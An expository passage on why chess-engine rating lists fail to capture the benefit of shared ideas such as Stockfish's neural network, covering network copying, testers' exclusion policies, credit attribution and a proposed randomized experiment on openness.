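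### How spillovers disappear from the ratings

Spillovers, the benefits that one project's work brings to another, are difficult to see in ratings because ratings measure only differences. If an open project publishes an idea that adds 90 points to its own engine, the rating gap between it and a closed rival depends partly on whether the rival adopts the idea too.

| What the closed rival does | Open engine's gain over its old version | Change in its lead over the rival |
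|---|---|---|
| Ignores the idea | 90 | 90 |
| Adopts part of it and gains 60 points | 90 | 30 |
| Adopts all of it and gains 90 points | 90 | 0 |

In the last row, both engines have become 90 points stronger, so a comparison of the open engine with the closed one shows no benefit from publication. Such a comparison captures less of an idea's value as the idea spreads. A tester can measure the gain by keeping old versions in the pool, but the new versions will usually contain many other changes that may also affect their ratings.

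The neural network spread in this way. A joking 2021 post on Leela Chess Zero's blog remarked that almost all the top chess engines already had one. Some programmers copied Stockfish's network file. In *Leela data worth +20 elo*, Quisinsky named seven other engines on his rating list that used it. If the file had added 90 points to each of them, their gains would total 630 points, all from one network. Such a total measures how widely people used an idea, so we need the leading engine's gain to measure how far the idea advanced the best play.

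Sharing can also affect which engines testers include on a list. Shortly before Stockfish 14 was released, Graham Banks wrote in *Stockfish 14 release round the corner* (2021) that CCRL would not test it because of Leela's data. He said the list accepted engines of this type only if their networks had learned from their own games. By March 2022, forum members were complaining that CCRL tested Stockfish anyway but still left out other engines with borrowed networks. Andrew Grant, who writes the engine Ethereal, said that CEGT had withdrawn versions of Fire after he pointed out that they used a Stockfish network. Lists that exclude engines for borrowing may omit the ones that gained most from sharing.

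Credit for the 93 points from Stockfish's first network could also be divided among several people. Nasu invented the design, Noda adapted it to chess, and the volunteers on Fishtest confirmed that it worked. If all three contributions were indispensable, giving each full credit would count the same points three times. Isozaki and the Stockfish developers whose search code he had used in shogi could claim a share too.

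Sharing may also have brought forward some gains that would have come anyway. If chess programmers would have invented an equally good network on their own in 2023, the transfer from shogi gave Stockfish about 93 points for three years and nothing after that. If they would never have found one, the transfer still contributes to every release. The match played when the network was merged would have had the same result either way.

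The announcements and code changes show that particular ideas, programs and data passed between projects, and matches show roughly how much some of them helped, but the matches don't measure the gain from openness itself. Leela's positions would have improved Stockfish's network just as much if Leela's team had shared them privately with Stockfish alone. Publication affects how many people can use the positions, how soon, and whether they need permission. To measure that effect, the owners of a new dataset could give it to a randomly chosen half of the interested engine teams and withhold it from the others for six months. Testers would then compare the two groups' progress against a fixed set of old engines. The teams with access would have to keep the data and any networks trained on it private until the six months were over, or the other group would benefit too.
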